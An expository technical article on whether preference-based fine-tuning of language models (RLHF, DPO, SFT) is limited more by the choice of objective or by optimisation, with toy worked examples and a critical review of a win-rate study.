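# Is preference-based fine-tuning limited more by optimisation or by the choice of objective?

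## What is a preference objective, what is its optimisation, and how can the two be told apart?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

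Each preference-based fine-tuning method has an objective, which is a formula that scores every possible version of the model, and an optimisation procedure, which changes the model's parameters to improve that score. When a fine-tuned model disappoints, the formula may have given its best score to a mediocre model, or training may have stopped far short of the model that scores best. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this distinction for RLHF, separating failure to describe the desired behaviour correctly from failure to approximate a well-described behaviour. The two problems need different fixes, since a better formula helps little if the procedure could not reach the optimum of the old one.

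To illustrate the distinction, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer B 80% of the time. Let p be the probability that the model answers B. Before fine-tuning, p is 0.2, and training can change only p.

### From preference pairs to rewards

Preference-based fine-tuning uses a set of preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which the SFT model generates both responses and human labellers choose between them. Labellers often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between labellers of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects, so a realistic account of preferences has to be probabilistic.

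The standard account is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Bradley–Terry makes a substantive assumption about preferences that real judges may not satisfy. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example with three responses. If people prefer the first to the second 60% of the time and the second to the third 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer the first to the third about 78% of the time.

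In the toy case, the odds in favour of B are four to one, so r(B) − r(A) = log 4, or about 1.39. Adding the same constant to both rewards would not change the preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it would not change the best policy either, so we can set r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1.39.

Nobody observes these rewards directly, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. With unlimited labels for A and B, the estimated difference would converge to 1.39. With ten labels, seven of them for B, it would be log(7/3), about 0.85.

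### The KL-penalised objective and its target

RLHF then trains the language model, which in this setting researchers call the policy, to score well on the reward model. An early example is the work of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2. Their objective has since become standard. For one prompt it is

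J(π) = average reward of π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where π is the policy and ref is the reference model, normally the model from which training started. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away. Beta sets the price of moving.

A reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. Korbak and colleagues stress a second reason for the penalty, which would hold even if the reward were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so the language model loses the variety it had.

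The objective has an exact solution, the target distribution:

target(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β · log(target/ref) + β · log Z, and put that into J. The reference terms cancel and leave

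J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ target)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof, which builds on older results about inference and control. Because Z does not depend on the policy, a policy's shortfall on the objective is exactly beta times its divergence from the target, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising that divergence.

With beta = 1, the weight of A is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the weight of B is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the target is p = 0.5. With beta = 0.5, the factor for B is 4² = 16, so the weights are 0.8 and 3.2 and the target is p = 0.8.

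### What a policy-gradient step does

A formula for the target does not produce a model that samples from it. A language model emits discrete words, so the reward of a finished response cannot be differentiated through the sampled words. RLHF therefore uses policy-gradient methods, most famously proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *RLCD* (2023) describes a cycle in which the model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the language model. The update makes a sampled response more likely if its score was above average and less likely if it was below. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model.

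The score, r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)), already includes the penalty. At the start of training on the toy prompt, the policy equals the reference, so the penalty is zero, four samples in five are A, and the average score is 0.28. A sampled A scores 0, which is below the average, so the step makes A slightly less likely. A sampled B scores 1.39, so the step pushes its probability up strongly. As p, the probability of B, rises, so does the penalty on B. At p = 0.5 with β = 1, both responses score 0.47 and the pushes cancel, so training that reaches the target stays there on average.

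### DPO: the same target through a different loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the rearranged formula for the target,

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

and read it in reverse: any policy π is the exact solution for some reward, namely this one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, drops out. The probability that a judge prefers response w to response l becomes

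σ(β · log(π(w|x)/ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x)/ref(l|x)))

and the DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs, with w the preferred response and l the rejected one. This is an ordinary classification loss. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and does so more forcefully when the policy's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Variants of DPO that likewise train the policy directly on pairs go by the name of direct alignment algorithms.

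On the toy prompt, the implied probability that B beats A is σ(β · log(4p/(1 − p))). With unlimited labels, the loss is lowest where this equals the true probability of 0.8. That happens at p = 0.5 for β = 1 and at p = 0.8 for β = 0.5, which are also the RLHF targets. A DPO run with β = 1 that stopped at p = 0.35 would imply that B wins 68% of the time, and increasing p would still lower the loss.

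*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with infinite data and perfect optimisation, RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the target. If the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines the limited-policy case in more detail.

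The methods also differ in where their responses come from. Offline training, such as standard DPO, uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. Online training samples responses from the current policy. PPO is online in this sense, and so is online DPO, which samples new pairs and has them labelled during training. Ziegler and colleagues instead used "online" and "offline" to describe whether people keep labelling new responses while the policy trains. By that definition, PPO with a frozen reward model is offline, even though its responses come from the current policy.

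### Win rate and best-of-n

Comparing objectives requires a measure that is independent of all of them. The usual measure is the win rate, which is the probability that a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed competitor's, averaged over prompts and both models' responses. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate is the only measure, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, that respects both the preferences and how often each model produces each response.

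Take the reference model as the competitor and count a tie, where both models give the same response, as half a win. The trained model answers B and the reference A with probability 0.8p, and wins 80% of those comparisons. It answers A and the reference B with probability 0.2(1 − p), and wins 20% of them. Adding half of the ties gives

win rate = 0.44 + 0.3p

The untrained model has p = 0.2 and a win rate of 0.5, because it is compared with itself. The target wins 0.59 of the time for beta = 1 and 0.68 of the time for beta = 0.5. A model that always answered B would win 0.74 of the time, the most any policy can achieve here.

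Best-of-n sampling provides a comparison without training the policy. The reference model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With a correct reward model, the toy prompt yields A only if all n samples are A, so p = 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Four samples give p = 0.59 and a win rate of 0.62, better than the exact solution of the penalised objective with beta = 1. The drawback is that every answer requires n generations when the model is used.

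### Three gaps

Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* splits a trained predictor's excess error into three parts, a division that is standard in learning theory. Approximation error arises because the best function in the chosen family is not the best function overall, estimation error because training uses a finite sample, and optimisation error because the algorithm stops before it has minimised the error on that sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) restates this split for neural networks.

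Preference learning needs a wider version of the approximation term, because the loss itself is in question as well as the family of models. The corresponding terms are:

- the objective gap, the shortfall that would remain if training solved the objective exactly with unlimited data. It includes the effects of beta, of the Bradley–Terry assumption and of a model too limited to represent the ideal;
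- the estimation gap, the further loss from learning preferences from few or noisy labels;
- the optimisation gap, the further loss because training stops short of the objective's own solution.

Now suppose the labels are unlimited and the optimiser stalls at p = 0.35 whatever beta the developer chooses. The benchmark is the ceiling of 0.74.

| Beta | Exact solution | Its win rate | Objective gap | Win rate at the stall | Optimisation gap |
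|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.545 | 0.135 |

Halving beta removes more than half of the objective gap, but the model is no better because the optimisation gap grows by the same amount. A developer who compared only the finished models would conclude that beta does not matter. That is true with this optimiser, even though the lower beta gives a better objective.

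The benchmark of 0.74 is somewhat questionable, because only a policy that always answers B reaches it, and the KL penalty exists to prevent that kind of collapse. Part of the objective gap is therefore win rate that the developer chose to give up.

A smaller optimisation gap is also not always better. If only three people had labelled the toy pair, B would have about a one in ten chance of winning at most one of the three votes. If it won exactly one, the exact solution for beta = 1 would be p = 0.11, with a win rate of 0.473, and a developer who never ran the optimiser would have the better model. Bottou and Bousquet found a related effect in ordinary learning. Under a fixed computing budget, the stochastic methods were the worst optimisers in their comparison but gave the best predictions on new data. Large reward models have a version of this problem called reward over-optimisation, in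 which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Why the gaps are hard to separate

In the toy case, anyone can compute the target and see how far training fell short of it. For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (word fragments), so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of even the 24-token length that Ziegler and colleagues studied.

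Those researchers measured an optimisation gap in one controlled task. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment, so that the true reward was known. They then drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the reward that an optimal policy would earn at a given KL divergence. After PPO had trained on two million continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, its policy earned significantly less reward than that optimum. Longer training largely closed the gap.

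The technique works only for policies that stay close to the reference. At a KL divergence of 10, which Ziegler and colleagues chose for their human-judged sentiment task, a typical response of the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference, so samples from the reference will rarely include it. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly make the estimate for larger divergences.

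Without the exact solution, a given result can have several explanations. If we collected ten labels for the toy pair, B would win seven or fewer about a third of the time. With exactly seven wins, a perfect optimiser at beta = 1 would end at p = 0.37 and win 0.55 of the time. The stalled optimiser achieves almost the same win rate with perfect labels, but more labels would correct only the perfectly optimised model.

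Experiments can still tell the causes apart by changing one thing while holding another fixed. If the judge is itself a model, the experimenter can train against its exact preferences, which removes the estimation gap. If a new optimiser raises the win rate under an unchanged objective, the old one had not fully optimised that objective. If better targets don't produce better models, as in the table, the optimiser may be at fault. Zhang and Ranganath use this kind of reasoning to attribute much of RLHF's shortfall to optimisation.

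Such designs are weak because changing the loss rarely changes only the solution. Beta shows this even with two responses. At the start of training, the average policy-gradient push on p is the same for any beta, because the penalty has no effect yet. The push from the DPO loss is proportional to beta, so halving beta halves it, although some optimisers rescale their steps and offset part of the difference. Halving beta also moves the target from a KL divergence of 0.22 from the reference to one of 0.83. A DPO run with the smaller beta therefore has further to go and a weaker initial push, so a poor result after a fixed number of steps does not show that its objective is worse. The choice of reward model raises the same difficulty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still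 make training extremely slow.

Conversely, techniques meant to make optimisation easier can change the objective. Practitioners often clip the log ratio log(π/ref) so that rare extreme samples do not destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces a mismatch with the original objective that no amount of data removes.

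Tang and colleagues also show how estimation depends on optimisation. Their bound on the damage from reward-model error multiplies the error on the training data by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the distribution of the labelled responses. If those responses came from the reference model, the factor on the toy prompt is 1.07 for a policy stalled at p = 0.35, 1.25 at p = 0.5 and 1.80 at p = 0.8. An optimiser that gets closer to a distant target therefore narrows the optimisation gap but may widen the estimation gap.

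Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that earlier analyses set the optimisation gap to zero by estimating a reward, putting it into the formula for the target and treating the result as the trained policy. Their own analysis keeps a separate term for optimisation. For stochastic gradient ascent, their bound on the total shortfall, leaving aside logarithmic factors, is the sum of a term that shrinks as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of training steps, and one that shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of prompts. Halving the first term takes 256 times as many steps, while halving the second takes four times as many prompts. These are upper limits, and real training may do far better. The analysis also assumes that the true reward is known and is a linear function of fixed features, so it cannot show how much of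 a real model's shortfall comes from the optimiser.

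## What did the study that blamed optimisation find?

Zhang and Ranganath of New York University set out to measure how much a real model's performance depends on the objective and how much on the optimiser. They trained a small language model under 72 combinations of objective and data, and compared each result with the model it started from. Objectives with better exact solutions did not reliably produce better models. The final training loss predicted a model's win rate better than any feature of the objective did.

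This result is surprising given the study's theory, which ranks RLHF's objective above those of DPO and SFT. The theory starts from the question of what a preference-trained model should be good at.

### Why win rate is the yardstick

Preference data have four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, two models that respond to them, and a judge. The developer chooses the prompts and the models but can only observe what the judge prefers. Zhang and Ranganath ask which measures of quality follow from these ingredients alone, and they set two requirements.

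They call one requirement preference-consistency. If there is a single prompt, and the model always gives one response while a competitor always gives another, the measure must rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's response. Without this requirement, a model could earn a high score while producing only responses that people dislike.

The other requirement, prevalence-consistency, is that the score of a mixture of models must be the weighted average of the models' scores. For example, if a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first model's score plus 70% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

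Any model is a mixture of single responses, so its score has to be a weighted average of scores from the one-response case. That leaves only one form:

score = average of h(P(y preferred to y₀))

The average runs over prompts, the model's responses y and the competitor's responses y₀, and h can be any strictly increasing function. Zhang and Ranganath call this score the h-win rate. It equals the ordinary win rate when h leaves the probability unchanged. For the toy prompt with responses A and B, every h-win rate increases linearly with p, the probability of answering B.

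Several popular measures fail the test. One is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in a fixed dataset for which the model makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. It doesn't account for how often the model would produce either response. Average reward passes only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, in which case it equals, up to a constant, the h-win rate with h(P) = log(P/(1 − P)), the logit function.

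Later work on best-of-n sampling supports focusing on comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists when people supply only pairwise choices, and measures a reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that preference data can determine a win rate without the Bradley–Terry assumption. But the uniqueness result covers only what the comparisons contain, and a developer may care about other things, such as how harmful the losing responses are.

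### Objectives that maximise win rate directly

If the h-win rate is the right measure, the obvious objective is the h-win rate itself. Zhang and Ranganath call the family of methods that use this objective win rate optimisation. RLHF belongs to the family, with the logit as h and preference probabilities from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Changing h, the competitor or the preference estimate gives other members. The competitor can be a second model trained at the same time, as in Nash learning from human feedback.

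The choice of h determines which differences in preference count most. Suppose one response beats each of two competing responses 60% of the time, while another beats the first competitor 99% of the time and the second only 30%. The uneven response has the higher average under the identity (0.645 against 0.60) and under the logit. The steady response has the higher average under the logarithm, which penalises likely defeats more. The best response can vary with h in this way only if preferences violate Bradley–Terry. Zhang and Ranganath prove that when Bradley–Terry holds, every h has the same best policy, and that this policy has the highest win rate against any competitor.

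That agreement ends once the objective includes a KL penalty. The target distribution then has the same form as in RLHF, with the average of h(P) in place of the reward:

target(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) · exp(average of h(P(y preferred to y₀)) / β)

On the toy prompt, with β = 1 and the reference model as competitor, the target is p = 0.5 for the logit, 0.30 for the logarithm and 0.25 for the identity. The reference model has p = 0.2, so the same β allows a much larger change under the logit than under the identity.

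Without the KL penalty, every objective in the family has two properties. Win rate-correspondence means that any change to the model that improves the objective also improves the model's h-win rate. Win rate-consistency means that the exact solution of the objective has the highest h-win rate. Both hold because the objective is the h-win rate itself. The KL penalty weakens them slightly. An improvement in the penalised objective must raise the h-win rate or bring the model closer to the reference, and the exact solution has the highest h-win rate among models that are no further from the reference than it is.

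### Why a lower DPO loss can mean a worse model

Although DPO shares RLHF's target, it lacks win rate-correspondence, which means that progress on the loss need not be progress towards winning.

Adding a third response, C, to the toy prompt shows how this can happen. C loses to A 80% of the time and to B 94% of the time. The reference model answers A 72% of the time, B 18% and C 10%, and the preference pairs compare only A with B. With β = 1, any model that gives A and B equally often has the lowest possible DPO loss, 0.50, compared with 0.69 before training. A model that answers A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60% has this loss, but its win rate against the reference is only 0.37. It has also moved away from the reference, so it is worse than the reference on both quantities that RLHF's objective measures.

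Zhang and Ranganath give their own numerical counterexamples and show that drawing the training pairs from the initial model does not remove the problem, because the policy changes during training and the pairs stop representing its outputs.

Drawing new responses throughout training would keep the pairs representative, but the loss would still measure how well the policy's implied probabilities match the judge's. A policy with p = 0.9 on the original two-response prompt wins 71% of the time, but it implies that B beats A 97% of the time when the true rate is 80%. If each training pair contains one response from this policy and one from the reference, its loss is 0.73, worse than the untrained model's 0.69. Zhang and Ranganath plotted this online loss against win rate for many possible policies, and in many pairs of policies, the one with the lower loss also had the lower win rate.

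Experiments on language models show the same mismatch. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that ranking accuracy tracks win rate only while the model stays close to its reference model. Zhang and Ranganath both worked on that study, and their later theory offers an explanation for its result.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked DPO training on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. As the model moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on unseen preference pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. The study also ran RLHF with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. In that run, the learned reward and the win rate rose together. At small KL divergences,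 however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO for the same divergence.

A developer who saves several versions of a DPO model during training should therefore choose between them by win rate instead of validation loss. The mismatch may also explain why some developers get better results by stopping DPO after one pass through the data, well before any sign of overfitting.

### How much SFT can gain

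Developers can also use SFT to train a model on preferences, by having it imitate the preferred response from each pair. This method lacks win rate-correspondence, because its loss measures imitation. It also lacks win rate-consistency, since even perfect imitation with unlimited data generally falls short of the highest win rate.

Zhang and Ranganath calculate exactly how far perfect imitation goes. If both responses in each pair come from the initial model, then

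win rate over the initial model = 0.5 + 2 × variance of average preference

The average preference of a response is the probability that it beats a random response from the initial model. The variance is taken over the initial model's responses to a prompt, then averaged over prompts.

In the toy case, B has an average preference of 0.74 and A has one of 0.44. The initial model answers B 20% of the time, so the variance of the average preference is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.0144, and the win rate after SFT is 0.529. Counting the pairs gives the same result. Both responses are B in 4% of pairs, and 32% of pairs contain one A and one B, with B preferred in four fifths of those. B is therefore the preferred response in 29.6% of all pairs, and a model that answers B that often has a win rate of 0.529. RLHF's target with β = 1 has a win rate of 0.59.

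The gain is small because the judge rarely has a clear preference among the initial model's responses. If all the responses were equally good, the variance in average preference would be zero and SFT would bring no gain. At the other extreme, suppose the model never produces the same response twice and the judge always ranks the responses in the same strict order. Average preferences are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12, and SFT wins two thirds of the time, as does best-of-two sampling with such a judge.

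Selecting the training examples more strictly can increase the gain. Zhang and Ranganath extend the theorem to any rule for choosing which responses to keep. The gain becomes the covariance between a response's chance of selection and its average preference, divided by the overall chance of selection. Suppose the developer in the toy case throws away every pair whose two responses are identical. Only 32% of the pairs remain, but B is preferred in 80% of them, and perfect imitation now gives a win rate of 0.68. The discarded pairs contained no information about preferences, and training on them mostly taught the model to keep answering A.

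### The experiment

In theory, then, RLHF has the strongest objective of the three methods. To test whether this advantage holds after training, Zhang and Ranganath used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023 with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the Anthropic comparisons (HH) and OpenAssistant (OASST), a dataset of conversations in which people ranked the replies. For each dataset, they first trained Pythia on the responses, then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference.

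They then removed the uncertainty about what people prefer. For each dataset they trained a judge model, replaced all the human labels with the judge's, and used the same judge to measure the final win rates. Within the experiment, this judge's preferences are the true ones, so they call it the oracle.

The training runs differed in four respects:

- the dataset, HH or OASST;
- the source of preferences, which was the oracle itself, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the oracle's labels, or an imperfect judge trained on them without the Bradley–Terry assumption;
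- the transformation h, which was the identity, the logarithm or the logit;
- beta, which was 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001.

That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 settings. The reward model agreed with the oracle's labels on 81% of HH pairs and 83% of OASST pairs, and the imperfect judge agreed with them on 85% and 80%. Zhang and Ranganath trained every setting with the PPO implementation in TRL, an open-source library.

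The runs that train on the oracle's own preferences have no estimation gap. Reward over-optimisation cannot explain a poor result in these runs either, because the oracle provides both the training signal and the final score.

### What the trained models did

Zhang and Ranganath first compared the win rates that theory predicts for RLHF, DPO and SFT on OASST with those of the trained models. SFT performed about as predicted. DPO did too at the larger values of β, but it fell short at the smaller ones, and RLHF fell well short. RLHF's win rate should have kept rising as β fell, but it rose from 58% at β = 1 to 67% at β = 0.1, then dropped to 64% and 62% at still smaller values.

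A flawed reward model might have caused the shortfall, so the study replaced that model with the oracle. The results got worse. The table gives win rates over the reference model, in per cent, for these runs and some others.

| Dataset | Preferences from | h | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | reward model (RLHF) | logit | 58.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
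| OASST | oracle | logit | 46.2 | 53.7 | 44.3 | 49.6 |
| HH | reward model (RLHF) | logit | 54.6 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| HH | oracle | logit | 48.6 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 42.0 |
| HH | imperfect judge | logit | 69.2 | 48.7 | 42.0 | 69.2 |
| HH | oracle | identity | 45.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 65.3 |
| HH | reward model | log | 49.5 | 41.8 | 33.8 | 35.4 |

With the logit, the oracle did worse than the learned reward model in all eight comparisons. On HH, the imperfect judge gave one of the best results at β = 1, poor results at the next two values, and the same good result again at β = 0.001. Of the 72 trained models, 19 had a win rate below 50% against the model they started from.

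One of those failures is clear evidence of an optimisation gap. With the oracle, the identity and β = 1, the objective is the win rate minus the KL penalty. The untrained model scores 0.5, since its penalty is zero. The trained HH model has a win rate of 0.451, and the penalty lowers its score further. PPO therefore made the model worse at the objective it was meant to improve, at least on the test prompts.

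Zhang and Ranganath then tested whether, across all the settings, those with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers, and found a clear association (p = 0.0000827). The same test gave p-values of 0.133 for beta and 0.968 for the source of preferences. For the transformations, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of results could plausibly come from one distribution. The p-values for the three pairs were 0.54, 0.87 and 0.87. They concluded that success in optimisation matters more than the target distribution.

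### Do the correlations support that conclusion?

The association with training loss is weaker evidence than one might infer from its p-value. PPO's loss depends on the preference scores that training is meant to raise, and in the oracle runs those scores come from the same judge that later computes the win rate. So some correlation would be likely even if every run had optimised its objective equally well and some objectives were better than others.

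Losses from different settings are also in different units. The identity produces scores between 0 and 1, the logit is unbounded, and beta rescales the penalty. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge this and find it surprising that a common trend appears anyway. A more convincing test would be to repeat one setting many times with different random seeds or learning rates and check whether the runs with lower loss had higher win rates.

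A p-value is also a poor measure of an effect's size. If the test covered all 72 settings, a p-value of 0.0000827 corresponds to a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.45. The ranking of the losses would then account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranking of the win rates.

The high p-values for the design choices are no proof that those choices were unimportant. Spearman's test looks for a steady rise or fall, and beta had a different effect. Averaged over the nine settings at each value, the win rates were:

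| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 52.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| OASST | 53.7 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 58.5 |

On both datasets 0.1 was the best value and 1 the worst, a pattern that a test for a steady trend would largely miss.

Which transformation did better depended on the dataset. On HH, the identity beat the logarithm in 11 of 12 matched settings, with an average win rate of 62%, compared with 46% for the logarithm. On OASST, the identity beat the logarithm in only three of 12 settings, and its average was 57%, compared with 60%. Pooling the datasets hides much of this difference.

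Some of the results match the exact solution. With β = 1, the identity permits only a small departure from the reference, so its target should win only slightly more than half the time. All six models trained this way had win rates below 54%. Reducing β to 0.1 improved every model and raised the average from 49% to 65%. Reducing it further should have helped again, but the average fell to 62%. In these runs, the objective seems to have been the tighter limit at β = 1, while optimisation was a more likely limit at the lower values.

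The comparison between the oracle and the reward model is also flawed, because switching to the oracle made the training signal noisier as well as more accurate. In most settings, each training score came from comparing the policy's response with one random response from the reference model. On the toy prompt with the logit, an answer of B would score 1.39 if the reference model answered A, and 0 if it answered B. For RLHF only, Zhang and Ranganath used the reward of the policy's response by itself, so B would always score 1.39.

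That noise may partly explain why the RLHF setting had the highest average win rate of the nine combinations of h and preference source on both datasets. If so, the poor oracle results still suggest a problem with optimisation, but they can't be used to measure how much harm the reward model's errors did.

### How far one PPO set-up can be trusted

According to the appendices, Zhang and Ranganath tried only three learning rates for PPO, all on OASST, and chose the highest. A higher rate might have worked better, and the best rate could differ for HH or for another beta or transformation. They selected the saved version of each model by policy loss and measured win rates on 100 test prompts. They report no repeated runs with different seeds, so a surprising cell, such as the 42.0% that falls between better results for the imperfect judge, could be due to an unlucky run.

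PPO's reputation also depends on who is running it. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a commentary in an AI research newsletter, describes off-the-record industry reports that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average. These reports are hard to check, and it is unclear which tests they refer to, but they suggest that a better-tuned PPO might have come closer to its predicted win rate. That would weaken the case against RLHF as a method but strengthen the claim that its results depend on optimisation.

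### Two opposite rankings

Zhang and Ranganath rank RLHF first, DPO second and SFT third by the quality of the objective, and they reverse that order for ease of optimisation. They consider SFT easier to optimise than DPO because DPO underperformed at low beta in their experiment and other researchers had reported difficulty training it.

The theorems support the ranking by objective if their assumptions hold. There is much less evidence for the ranking by ease of optimisation, mainly one comparison on OASST with a single small model.

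Based on the two rankings, Zhang and Ranganath recommend training RLHF and its relatives with several random seeds, since an unlucky run can give poor results even with a good objective. For SFT, they suggest collecting preferences over more varied responses, because the possible gain depends on that variety. They also see a reason to combine methods, because no single method leads both rankings.

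Zhang and Ranganath propose that researchers either design objectives that follow win rate more closely or find better ways to optimise the existing ones. Maximising a KL-penalised win rate is a form of variational inference, a set of techniques for approximating a probability distribution that is hard to sample from. Zhang and Ranganath suggest borrowing methods from statisticians in that field, who have long studied how to reduce the noise in gradient estimates. In a summary for general readers, they put their main claim cautiously, writing that better training "may matter more" than finding the perfect method on paper.

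## Why is reinforcement learning against a reward model hard to optimise?

Zhang and Ranganath's runs show that PPO can fall short of its own objective, or even move away from it, but not how this happens. Training may fail because the push towards better responses is too weak to move the model, or because the updates are so noisy or biased that the model moves the wrong way. Some causes affect any method that learns from sampled text, while others come from particular algorithms or from rounding in the software.

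### How the gradient vanishes

Take the toy prompt again, and let D be the reward of B minus the reward of A. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, the logit θ, with p = σ(θ). Without a KL penalty, the expected reward is r(A) + pD. Its slope with respect to θ, and the variance of the reward among the model's own responses, are

gradient = p(1 − p)D

reward variance = p(1 − p)D²

Both shrink when D is small and when p is close to 0 or 1. This is harmless near p = 1, where little improvement is possible. But at p = 0.001, where nearly all the possible improvement remains, the gradient is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, because good responses contribute to the gradient only as often as the model produces them.

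When SFT trains the model to imitate B, the gradient is instead 1 − p, which is largest when B is rare. If θ follows the exact gradient and D = 1.39, reinforcement learning needs 4.7 units of time to raise p from 0.2 to 0.5, and 731 units to raise it from 0.001 to 0.5. SFT needs 2.1 and 7.9 units for the same increases.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient of a prompt's expected reward is tiny when the model's responses to that prompt earn nearly equal rewards. For any language model that computes its word probabilities with a softmax, the gradient is at most a constant times the reward variance to the power 1/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates.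 Adam, the standard optimiser, does not remove the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation around it, and PPO barely raised the reward on those prompts. Poor exploration might have been the cause, since a model can't learn from good responses it never samples. To rule that out, they built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on examples where the starting model gave the right answer almost no probability, while SFT learned the same examples quickly.

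The problem therefore comes from following the gradient of expected reward, whichever algorithm is used. The most effective remedy in these experiments was a better starting point. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and higher learning rates and more random sampling made the result worse. Starting from an SFT model raised the reward to 0.54, and an SFT stage with only 40% of the steps and 1% of the examples gave 96% of the full benefit. Zhang and Ranganath also started from SFT models, so the extreme form of the problem is unlikely to explain their results, though a milder form could have slowed some runs.

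### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Reward variance depends on the reward model as well as on the policy. Razin and colleagues studied this in their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers. They proved that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is that of the initial policy's responses. This holds whether the gain is in the reward model's score or in true quality. The proof has to show more than a small initial gradient, because a gradient could start small and grow quickly. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy cannot soon leave the flat region.

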